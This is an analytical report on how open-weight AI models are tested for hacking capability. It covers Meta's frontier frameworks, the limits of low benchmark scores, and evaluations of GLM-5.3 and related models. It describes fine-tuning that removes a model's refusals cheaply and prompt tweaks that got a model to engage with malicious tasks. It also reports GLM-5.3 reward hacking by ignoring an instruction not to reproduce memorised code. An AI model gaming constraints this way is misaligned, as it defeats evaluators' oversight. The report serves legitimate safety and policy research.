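Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), the policy in force when it released Llama 4, starts from disasters Meta wants to prevent and works back to the skills a model would need to cause them. It lists three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity: the fully automated compromise of a large, well-defended company network, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day flaws in popular software, and widespread economic damage from scams. To be included, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve with existing tools and resources, and have immediate or irreversible effects.

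For each outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios that describe how someone could bring it about. In the company-network scenario, an AI system carries out the whole operation, from breaking in to stealing critical secrets or holding the company to ransom, either quickly or for much less than criminal services cost on the black market. Meta then derives enabling capabilities, the skills the attack would require, such as solving complex CTF challenges at a professional level.

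Meta also chooses a reference class of comparable models, both its own and other developers', to predict how a new model will perform and decide which tests to run. It then tests for the enabling capabilities. If the model performs too poorly on them to carry out a scenario, Meta continues training and monitors how the skills develop. Otherwise, it investigates further, for instance by comparing people who use the model with people who do not. Like OpenAI in its case for gpt-oss, Meta treats a missing skill as evidence of safety.

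A model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. If Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop development. A model was high-risk if it significantly helped an attacker without enabling a whole scenario, and Meta would not release it. Any model below that level was moderate-risk, and Meta could release it. Meta set no numerical limits because it thought the science of evaluation was not robust enough, and it left the judgement to experts and senior managers.

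"Uniquely enable" is a narrow standard for open weights. If two developers publish models that can each break into a well-defended company unaided, an attacker who lacked one could use the other, so on a literal reading neither model is critical.

### What changed in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this policy in April 2026. Meta now mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor but not necessarily an indispensable one.

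Meta also changed its baseline to what is possible without general-purpose AI, so a new model's contribution can count even if another AI model could do the same. The change is incomplete because Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the control group access to existing AI models. The company-network scenario is also broader. The 2025 version specified a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection, while the new one requires only the defences typical of that kind of network.

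These changes make it easier for a model to reach the high threshold, but the stated consequences are milder. At the critical level, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be smaller than the new wording implies, because under the 2025 framework Meta was already supposed to use mitigations to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk.

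Most of the mitigations Meta lists for hacking, such as rate limits and identity checks, depend on hosting the model. Only refusals are built into the weights. Meta also commits to judging its safeguards against adversaries suited to the form of release, which for open weights include people who can fine-tune the model. Because fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply, it is hard to see how a model rated high for hacking could qualify for open release.

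Section 4.2 in each version describes how Meta prepares a model for testing. In the 2025 version, Meta promised to take into account the tools and scaffolding an attacker might use to enhance the model, as well as obstacles such as cost and access to computing power. The section's main text lists fine-tuning only as a way to reduce risk. In the 2026 version, Meta promised that if it is considering releasing weights, it will do "domain-specific capability training to attempt to upper bound the capabilities of the model". It also promised to supply a scaffold suited to the task, give the model a generous budget for the task, and review its attempts for failures that would be easy to fix.

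This commits Meta to running a worst-case fine-tuning test, though Meta does not use that name. The commitment is less specific than OpenAI's account of gpt-oss. Meta does not say how much computing power it will use, what it will train the model on, or how well-funded an attacker it assumes.

Meta now sets numerical limits for the main hacking scenarios. It starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine or solving a puzzle from an old CTF competition, and calculates pass@10 for each category. If every category scores below 75%, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and does not need to run more realistic tests. If any category reaches 75%, Meta provisionally rates the model as high-risk and holds back its release until it has run harder tests. For Meta to confirm the high rating, the model might have to complete an attack on a realistic company network without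 setting off standard alarms, or produce a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

The first limit is fairly sensitive. If all challenges in a category were equally hard and attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt, p, at which a model reaches 75% would be given by

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75, so p ≈ 0.13.

A model that fails 87% of the time could therefore trigger further testing. The tuned gpt-oss would probably have stayed below this limit on challenges as hard as OpenAI's professional set. OpenAI estimated that the model would need hundreds of attempts to reach 75% on that set. Meta's simple challenges may be easier.

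The example for confirming a high rating is much less sensitive. A model that could manage only break-ins that set off alarms would not meet it, even though such attacks can still do serious damage if nobody responds in time.

A model's rating also depends on how Meta plans to release it. Meta tests fine-tuned versions only if it plans to publish weights or let customers fine-tune the model, so the same model could be rated moderate as a hosted service and high as an open release. Meta promises to update its published safety report if it opens a previously closed model. In 2025, Meta wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly. In the corresponding passage from 2026, it still presents sharing weights as a benefit, but only where this is consistent with the framework's processes.

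### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.2

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. The model has 30 billion parameters, runs on a single consumer graphics processor, and learned partly from the outputs of a much larger model. According to *Muse Glimmer* (2026), by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it was Meta's first open-weights release since Llama 4, though this leaves out Code World Model. Muse Glimmer scored 35 on the firm's index of general ability, against 14 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for Meta's closed flagship, Muse Spark 1.2.

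The Indian Express (2026) reported that Meta said it had evaluated Muse Glimmer against the standards in its safety framework. However, Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, states that the model is not "Frontier AI", the category the 2026 framework applies to, because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework's promise of capability training therefore did not apply.

The framework's definition includes models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It also includes models likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or to match one that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. An open model weaker than Meta's closed flagship will usually fall outside the definition, at least until Meta has judged one of its models dangerous.

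Meta's safety team assessed Muse Glimmer "as a matter of prudence". It ran several benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. Meta's model card, reposted by Unsloth as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, says the model performed roughly in line with others of its size and below larger open-weight models. The card reports no hacking tests. Meta rated the cyber risk "Moderate or lower risk (inferred)" because it judged Muse Glimmer broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same rating.

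That inference is based on a tested model, since Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes a cybersecurity assessment. But Muse Spark 1.0 was a closed release. Under the framework, Meta tests hosted models with tools and scaffolds, and adds fine-tuning only for models that outsiders will be able to fine-tune. A moderate rating for a closed model therefore does not show what a somewhat weaker model could do after an attacker had fine-tuned it.

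OpenAI's training of gpt-oss produced a negligible gain, which gives Meta some support. But OpenAI attributed that result mostly to the model's poor handling of long tasks, an area where Meta worked to make Muse Glimmer strong. Meta writes in the card that the model sustains plans over long workflows and, when a tool fails, diagnoses the error and tries again. It reports a score of 76.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks; gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%. The two companies may have used different scaffolds, and repairing software is not the same as attacking it, but the gap is still a reason to test Muse Glimmer directly.

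Meta could have tested Muse Glimmer directly without much effort, because the model is small and Meta's framework already describes a suite of simple challenges and a passing score. Running the suite on the released model, without extra training, would have replaced the inference with a measurement.

The commitment to capability training is more likely to apply to Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta released as a closed model on 5 August 2026. The Indian Express reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote five days later that the company would release the model's weights "soon". The AI model directory LLM Reference still listed them as unreleased in late August. Muse Spark 1.2 probably meets the definition of Frontier AI because it is the newest version of Meta's flagship. If so, Meta would have to attempt capability training before publishing the weights and update its safety report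 when it did.

### How the releases compare

Of these releases, only gpt-oss came with published results from training a model for cyberattacks. Meta's release documents gave less information about hacking as its models improved, from detailed results for Llama 3 to an inferred rating for Muse Glimmer.

| Release | Published evidence on hacking | Training toward attack | Reference models for hacking |
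|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, July 2024 | 62-person study, 85 autonomous runs, phishing and small exploit tests | None | Closed and open-weight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 72B |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Description of the tests, without scores, in Microsoft's copy of the card | None described | Unnamed peer models |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | CTF challenges and five cyber ranges | Yes, by Wallace and colleagues | o3 |
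| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Rating inferred from another model; no test in the card | None described | Muse Spark 1.0 |

Comparing OpenAI and Meta does not show how Google, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba test their own open models for hacking. Some of those companies' models appear in the evidence as reference models, but mostly for other risks. Meta compared Muse Glimmer with models from Google, Alibaba and Moonshot on chemical and biological questions, but the model's card has no such comparison for hacking. It therefore does not establish whether Muse Glimmer gave attackers a better hacking tool than the open models they could already download. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss also lacked this comparison.

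## The objection that a low score proves little

OpenAI, in its case for gpt-oss, and Meta, in its ratings of its Llama models, both infer safety from what a model failed to do. The objection is that a test shows only what one team achieved with its chosen methods in the time it had. The result is a lower bound on what the weights can do, and other people may get more out of them. An attacker needs only one method that the developer missed and can keep looking for years.

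A success in these tests is stronger evidence than a failure. If a tuned model breaks into a simulated network, its weights can support at least that much, and no later experiment will change this. A failure may mean the skill is out of the model's reach, but it may also mean that the team trained the model too briefly, chose the wrong practice material, built a clumsy scaffold or stopped after too few attempts. Readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

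A failure is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose a developer thinks at the outset that there is a chance P that someone could train its model to a dangerous level. Suppose also that, if this is possible, the developer's own test would discover it with probability d, and that the test never raises a false alarm. After a failed test, the remaining chance is

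P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)].

If P is 30%, a low score on a test that would discover the danger nine times in ten reduces the chance of danger to about 4%. If the test would discover it half the time, the chance falls to about 18%, and if only one time in ten, to about 28%. People who distrust low scores think that d, the test's chance of discovering the danger, is small or unknown. OpenAI's defence of its test amounts to a claim that d was large.

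### How much a weak method can miss

Normally nobody can measure d, because nobody knows what the best possible training would produce. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked around this by hiding knowledge that they knew a model had. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They then applied eight techniques for making a model forget such material, and tried to recover the knowledge from 65 altered models.

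In the best model from each of the eight techniques, the score had fallen to between 24% and 32%. Attacks that used only prompts raised it to 39% at most. Attacks that altered the model itself brought seven of the eight back to between 57% and 71%, and fine-tuning was especially effective. The eighth resisted, but it had lost so much of its ordinary fluency that few people would want to use it. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models tested. On 60 of them, it did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had never seen.

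A developer that tests an open-weight model only with prompts could therefore miss most of the capability an attacker would recover. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not report any fine-tuning tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

The experiment is weaker evidence about hacking, because it used one small model and recovered knowledge that someone had deliberately suppressed. On the original Llama 3 8B, where no knowledge had been suppressed, the best attack on the model's internals raised the score only from 70% to 71%. Recovering hidden facts quickly doesn't show much about how hard it is to add skill, which was the aim of OpenAI's hacking training.

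### Cheap gains around the model

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* measured hacking directly, using 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students. The researchers started with Alibaba's open-weight coding model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct and an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges. They limited themselves to eight processor-hours, which cost less than $36, and used no help from a stronger model or outside information.

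The model solved 58% of the challenges on a single attempt. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* reports that the best use of the small budget improved this by more than 40%, from about 21 challenges to at least 29. Part of that gain came from repeated attempts, which OpenAI's pass@12 already counts. But the model did even better when it revised its own instructions after each failure, with little extra compute. A pass@k score can therefore understate what a persistent attacker would achieve, even when k is large.

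Hacking suits this kind of improvement for two reasons. An attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt worked, because the hidden string or forbidden file either appears or does not. Success can also pay well, which may justify spending a lot on further attempts. The gains are harder to get on a live system, which may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block an address after a suspicious query. An attacker may get only one try on such a system, and has to improve the model beforehand on a copy of the target. The researchers found that this preparation tends to need more computing power.

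The result does not transfer directly to gpt-oss. The study used high-school-level challenges, on which gpt-oss already scored well, and OpenAI had trained the model extensively for long tasks, so there was probably less to gain. OpenAI's scaffold change improved results only slightly. The study still shows that an evaluator can miss large gains that take few resources to achieve. The researchers recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until scores stop improving, and publishing evidence that they have stopped.

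Time limits affect stronger models too. The model card *GLM-5.3*, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 36 tasks with a two-hour limit and 70 with a six-hour limit. A tester who stopped at two hours would have seen the model solve about half the tasks it could solve in six.

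Averages can also hide a model's best performance. The US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3 on a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, but TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it also finished the attack at least once. If a model finishes such a range in one of every ten attempts, an evaluator who makes only five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing no complete attack.

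### What more training did for one model

The clearest evidence from 2026 on training comes from two versions of the same model. In July, the AI security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks from the CyScenarioBench suite, and open-ended research into real targets. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model solved three demanding short tasks but none of the multi-stage attacks or research problems. It often completed the scouting or an early break-in but failed to carry its progress through the remaining steps. Irregular concluded that the main gap was in sustained execution and that the model's technical methods were comparatively strong. OpenAI had explained gpt-oss's failures in much the same way.

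Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. It is built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text.

| Benchmark, as reported by Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 |
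| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 |

According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.ai did not set out to build a hacking model, and the company said the skill emerged as it expanded its general training. A worst-case test that trained GLM-5.2 on a few hundred puzzles might have produced as little as OpenAI's did. In that case, it would have badly underestimated what the same base model could become.

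These are the developer's own figures, and Z.ai's card does not list the cost of the extra training. OpenAI's imagined attacker could not build such a model from scratch, as Z.ai can, and so might not be able to do what Z.ai did with a few million dollars. But an attacker does not have to do this work if a developer does it and publishes the result. In the case of GLM-5.3, any new harm arguably belongs to the later release, which should face its own test. That reasoning fails when a state or company privately improves someone else's published weights.

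The tools for improving a model also get better after its release, while its test result stays fixed. A developer testing in August 2025 could use only the tools available then. Outside cybersecurity, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that the same open-weight model gained more when the researchers used a newer frontier model.

### What CTF challenges and ranges leave out

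Even perfect elicitation would only show how well a model does on a benchmark. A typical CTF challenge or cyber range has a guaranteed way in and nobody to repair the server or disconnect the intruder. Scores therefore overestimate how well a model would do in real attacks, which makes a low score stronger evidence that the model would do poorly in them.

A low score is also weaker evidence because developers mostly measure a model working alone, while a human attacker can restart a stalled command, rule out a dead end or supply a stolen password. OpenAI's assisted conditions, which give the model a rough plan or part of the code, imitate this help only crudely. Benchmarks also reward solving hard problems, but a model that fails professional puzzles might still be useful for checking thousands of small firms for one well-known weakness, which neither type of test measures.

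Progress through a cyber range is also hard to interpret. TechInformed notes that later steps in NIST's range take longer and require more specialist knowledge. So a model that reaches step 17 of 32 has done less than half the work, and one more step near the end may matter more than several at the start.

Some evaluators have begun to fill these gaps. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, lists tasks in which a model must avoid detection by security controls. The firm's open-ended research suite uses real software, with no guarantee that a solution exists. GLM-5.2 solved nothing in that suite, but it investigated odd behaviour and built its own tools in ways that Irregular considered relevant to real research.

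Developers sometimes conflate a benchmark with the skill it stands for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its CTF suite as a "meaningful proxy" for the help Beam could give attackers, because the tasks demand autonomous work from start to finish. That is a reasonable case for using the suite, but the developer then concludes from the results that Beam's offensive capability is "competent but clearly bounded". The score describes only how that version of Beam did on those challenges, so it doesn't establish how capable someone could make the model with more training, or how the model would fare against a defended network.

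### Irregular's evaluation of GLM-5.3

A score can also overstate a model's skill, as in an evaluation that Irregular published in October 2026. The firm tested the official release of GLM-5.3 on 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* describes scenarios in which the model has to choose a line of attack, coordinate steps that depend on one another, and recover when an approach fails.

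GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, found other routes through the simulated network and coordinated work on several machines. It operated remote desktops automatically and wrote and repaired its own scripts to extract the target data.

Irregular called this its strongest result for any open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, a Swedish news report, says that Kimi K3 became the first open model to complete a whole scenario only in August. Closed models remain well ahead. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Realtid reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve. The tests were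 not identical, so these results are only roughly comparable. "At least once" is also a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds on one run in many counts the same as one that succeeds every time.

The three completed attacks are more conclusive than a failed test could be, because they show that a model anyone can download can complete some multi-stage attacks, at least when nobody is defending the network. They also show how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated, since GLM-5.2 had completed none in July.

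Irregular ran a different test of the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, and its scores were less trustworthy. GLM-5.3 had to identify flaws that evaluators had planted in open-source code. Irregular reviewed transcripts of successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the runs it examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered copy and look for the difference.

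In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so 80% of the successes would not necessarily have disappeared without it. The 80% figure also covers only the planted flaws, so it is not evidence that GLM-5.3 relied on memory in the three network attacks.

That test had no rule against using memory. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, Irregular then ran a separate evaluation in which it explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular classed this as reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by bypassing a constraint the task was meant to impose.

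A model that remembers a program's original code can find a recently inserted flaw by comparing the two versions. This doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original, because both versions contain it. A high score on planted flaws therefore exaggerates a model's ability to find zero-days in familiar software. Recall would be more useful to an attacker targeting a company that runs an outdated program, if the model remembers the corrected version.

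Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code. Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model remembers, and GLM-5.3 ignored a direct instruction not to use it. Evaluators can test models on unpublished code, or read the transcripts to see how the model reached each answer. Without such checks, a success shows that a model can produce the right answer, but not whether it has the skill the test is meant to measure.

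This matters most for middling scores, which may combine too little elicitation with too much recall, and less for a low score like gpt-oss's.

### How far OpenAI's answer goes

OpenAI foresaw much of this objection. It argues that its training methods were strong, that it expected its set-up to favour gpt-oss, and that hacking practice did not fix the model's failures in long tasks.

The quality of OpenAI's training is the best reason to believe that d was fairly high. A criminal group that copied OpenAI's approach with worse equipment would probably do no better, but attackers can choose a different approach. The cheap gains in the Princeton-led study of Qwen came largely from changes around the model, such as revised instructions and longer runs, and OpenAI explored such changes much less than it explored training.

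OpenAI's extra experiments give some evidence that its methods could add little more, since none raised the score by more than four points. But Wallace and colleagues estimated that the score would keep rising over hundreds of repeated attempts, so the published result does not meet the standard of testing until scores stop improving.

A set-up that favours gpt-oss supports the conclusion that it is weaker than o3, but doesn't show how much better either model could become. If OpenAI's testers had also drawn out too little of o3's ability, both models could be closer to High than they looked.

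The argument about general weaknesses has held up worst. GLM-5.2 also handled long tasks poorly, and broader training reduced that weakness enough for the next version to complete three attacks. OpenAI can fairly answer that gpt-oss had already received extensive general training, but Z.ai had also post-trained GLM-5.2 and still made large gains with further training.

The people most able to exploit such gains are well-funded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI together with Z.ai, argues that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The barrier is lower for gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one processor. OpenAI's test is therefore more convincing about small criminal groups than about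 the advanced attackers OpenAI worries about most.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set the triggers in their pre-release tests more conservatively for open-weight models than for closed ones. A lower bound can still support a release if the margin is wide enough that even a large improvement would leave the model short of the threshold. The failures of gpt-oss on the cyber ranges suggest that its margin was wide in August 2025, though OpenAI did not quantify it.

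## The case for using test results to restrict weights

A high score is much stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous skill than a low score is that it lacks one. The argument for control builds on this. If a model can find and exploit serious software flaws, if anyone who downloads it can strip out its refusals, and if nobody can recall the copies, a government that wants to prevent misuse has to act before publication. On this view, a test that demonstrates the skill gives the government grounds to do so.

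GLM-5.3 is the strongest case so far. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners tested it in the meantime, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then published the weights, although it concedes in its *GLM-5.3* model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

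### What evaluators found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. The journalists Baptista and Chen report the results and note that nobody had independently verified them. The two models were about equally good at finding flaws, and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was clearly weaker at turning a flaw into a working attack. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

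The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an earlier report by CAISI and its British counterpart, explains how CAISI estimates such lags. CAISI combines results from many tasks into one score, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points behind solves it about 9% of the time. CAISI can then compare a new model's score with the trend line for leading US models.

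How far open-weight models lag in cyber capability depends on the benchmarks. Using the research group Epoch AI's index, Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. UK AISI had estimated four to seven months for GLM-5.2. Some of the US models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users. An attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI would have turned away could not have used those models four months earlier, so GLM-5.3's capability was new to that attacker.

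On 29 September, Anthropic published its own evaluation, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and restricted because of its hacking skill. The test, ExploitBench, consists of flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

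Those success rates, 12% and 14%, are too close to show which model is better. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.3 percentage points, and the observed gap is 1.5. The real uncertainty is larger because ExploitBench has only 41 tasks. If Anthropic made ten attempts at each, as seems likely, the 50 successes could have come from as few as five tasks. The result supports a claim that GLM-5.3 is roughly as good on this benchmark as Mythos Preview, which was by then five months old. It does not conflict with Z.ai's finding that GLM-5.3 trails the newer Mythos 5.

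Anthropic's count is also stricter than the ExploitBench percentages that Z.ai published, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash. In the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The leading US models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. A model with public weights that completes exploits at all is therefore a substantial change from what was available in July.

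Results from Anthropic's internal benchmark, which tests whether a model can take control of a program's execution, support the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, while Kimi K3 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed none. GLM-5.2 had also failed all of the tasks.

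The most persuasive results came from work on real software. In a session Kumari describes, GLM-5.3 spent a day looking for unknown flaws in a browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The model found several and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another experiment, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws. The model built a working exploit from them in eight hours, using $20.40 in usage fees and 20 minutes of the researcher's time.

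Nobody had planted the browser flaws or guaranteed that they existed, so the model could not have found them by comparing an altered program with the original it remembered. This removes one of the main doubts about benchmark scores. But professional security researchers at an AI company chose the targets and steered the sessions, so the results are good evidence that GLM-5.3 makes an expert much faster and weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with it.

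Fasano and colleagues also weakened the model's refusals using about $4,400 of computing, which cut its refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three benchmarks with little loss of general ability. Even the unaltered model usually engaged with malicious tasks after simple changes to the request, but the same changes failed against safeguarded Claude models. These findings matter as much to the case for restricting weights as the exploit scores do.

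### Evidence from the previous model, and who produced it

GLM-5.2, released in June, had already worried evaluators. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its hacking skill similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and described its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the safety nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it.

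The incomplete benchmark makes SaferAI's capability comparison less certain, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. UK AISI and CAISI avoid this problem by testing closed US models with their safeguards switched off. But SaferAI's set-up is closer to an ordinary attacker's situation, with safeguards on Claude and none on GLM-5.2. In the words of SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A somewhat weaker model that always cooperates may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually declines.

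Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so a finding that free rival models are dangerous is good for its business. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was considering going public when it published the evaluation. Tom's Hardware also finds it unsurprising that the model's refusals could be removed, given how common altered models already are.

CAISI's broadly matching findings are the best reason to take Anthropic's numbers seriously, but CAISI has interests of its own. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the US commerce secretary describing the work, which tested a Chinese company's models, as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Results from Irregular, a private security firm, add some support from outside both organisations.

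All of these evaluators except Z.ai and its partners tested GLM-5.3 after its release. They measured the model more or less as Z.ai had made it, or with its refusals weakened, and did not report training it to attack. So none of this work was a worst-case fine-tuning test. This only slightly weakens the case for restricting weights, because a model that already succeeds needs no further training to show that it is capable.

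### What Anthropic and others have asked for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, although its warnings had led some people to assume it wanted one (Amodei, 2026, *Our position on open-weights models*). He also wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He was responding to reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, a ban he did not think would address his main security concerns.

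Dario Amodei's greatest concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights, and keeping American businesses from using a Chinese model would not reduce it. According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, he instead asked for controls on chip exports, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and mandatory safety testing.

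His later proposals are more specific about testing but do not call for restricting open weights. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, his September essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. On 30 November he proposed five rules to US lawmakers. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and a model's training or deployment could be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

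That last rule could strongly affect open weights, even though InfoCom's account mentions no provision aimed at them. If a model exceeds a limit for hacking, and the safeguards that count are the ones a company can enforce only while it hosts the model, the developer could offer the model as a service but could not publish it. This follows from the rule as InfoCom describes it, and Amodei may intend to treat open models differently.

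Anthropic made similar requests after evaluating GLM-5.3. Kumari reports that the company wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and developers to put safeguards around models with advanced hacking skills. Others have issued warnings without proposing a rule, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who posted on 17 August about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

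In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe argues that many attackers had avoided relying on AI for long operations because using a hosted model risks detection and a closed account. With near-frontier weights available, they can work unseen, and Saxe expects a criminal market to grow up around running such models for paying customers. He also complains that defenders were denied access to Mythos at the same time, so part of his remedy is wider access to closed models.

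### How US export law treats published weights

Export control is the obvious legal tool for a government that wants to keep a capability out of foreign hands. Under US rules, a company may need a licence to export controlled software or technical knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most of these rules through the Export Administration Regulations.

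The regulations leave out most technology and software that someone has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a website that anyone can visit is enough, so a developer that puts a model's weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download has generally placed them outside the regulations, however good the model is at hacking. The exclusion protects scientific publishing and open-source software, and it reflects how hard it is to control what is already public.

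The government has already made exceptions. Since 2020, files that let a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine make a gun's frame or receiver have remained subject to government controls even if someone posts them online. Publishers of some encryption software have to notify the government. An exception for dangerous model weights could be legally possible too, though it would probably face a free-speech challenge, as controls on encryption code did in the 1990s.

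In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which included the first US export rule to cover the weights of AI models. The rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold Meta later used in its definition of Frontier AI. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to much of the world. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one.

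The bureau reasoned that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at that time, which left room to restrict weights if open models became more dangerous. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation.

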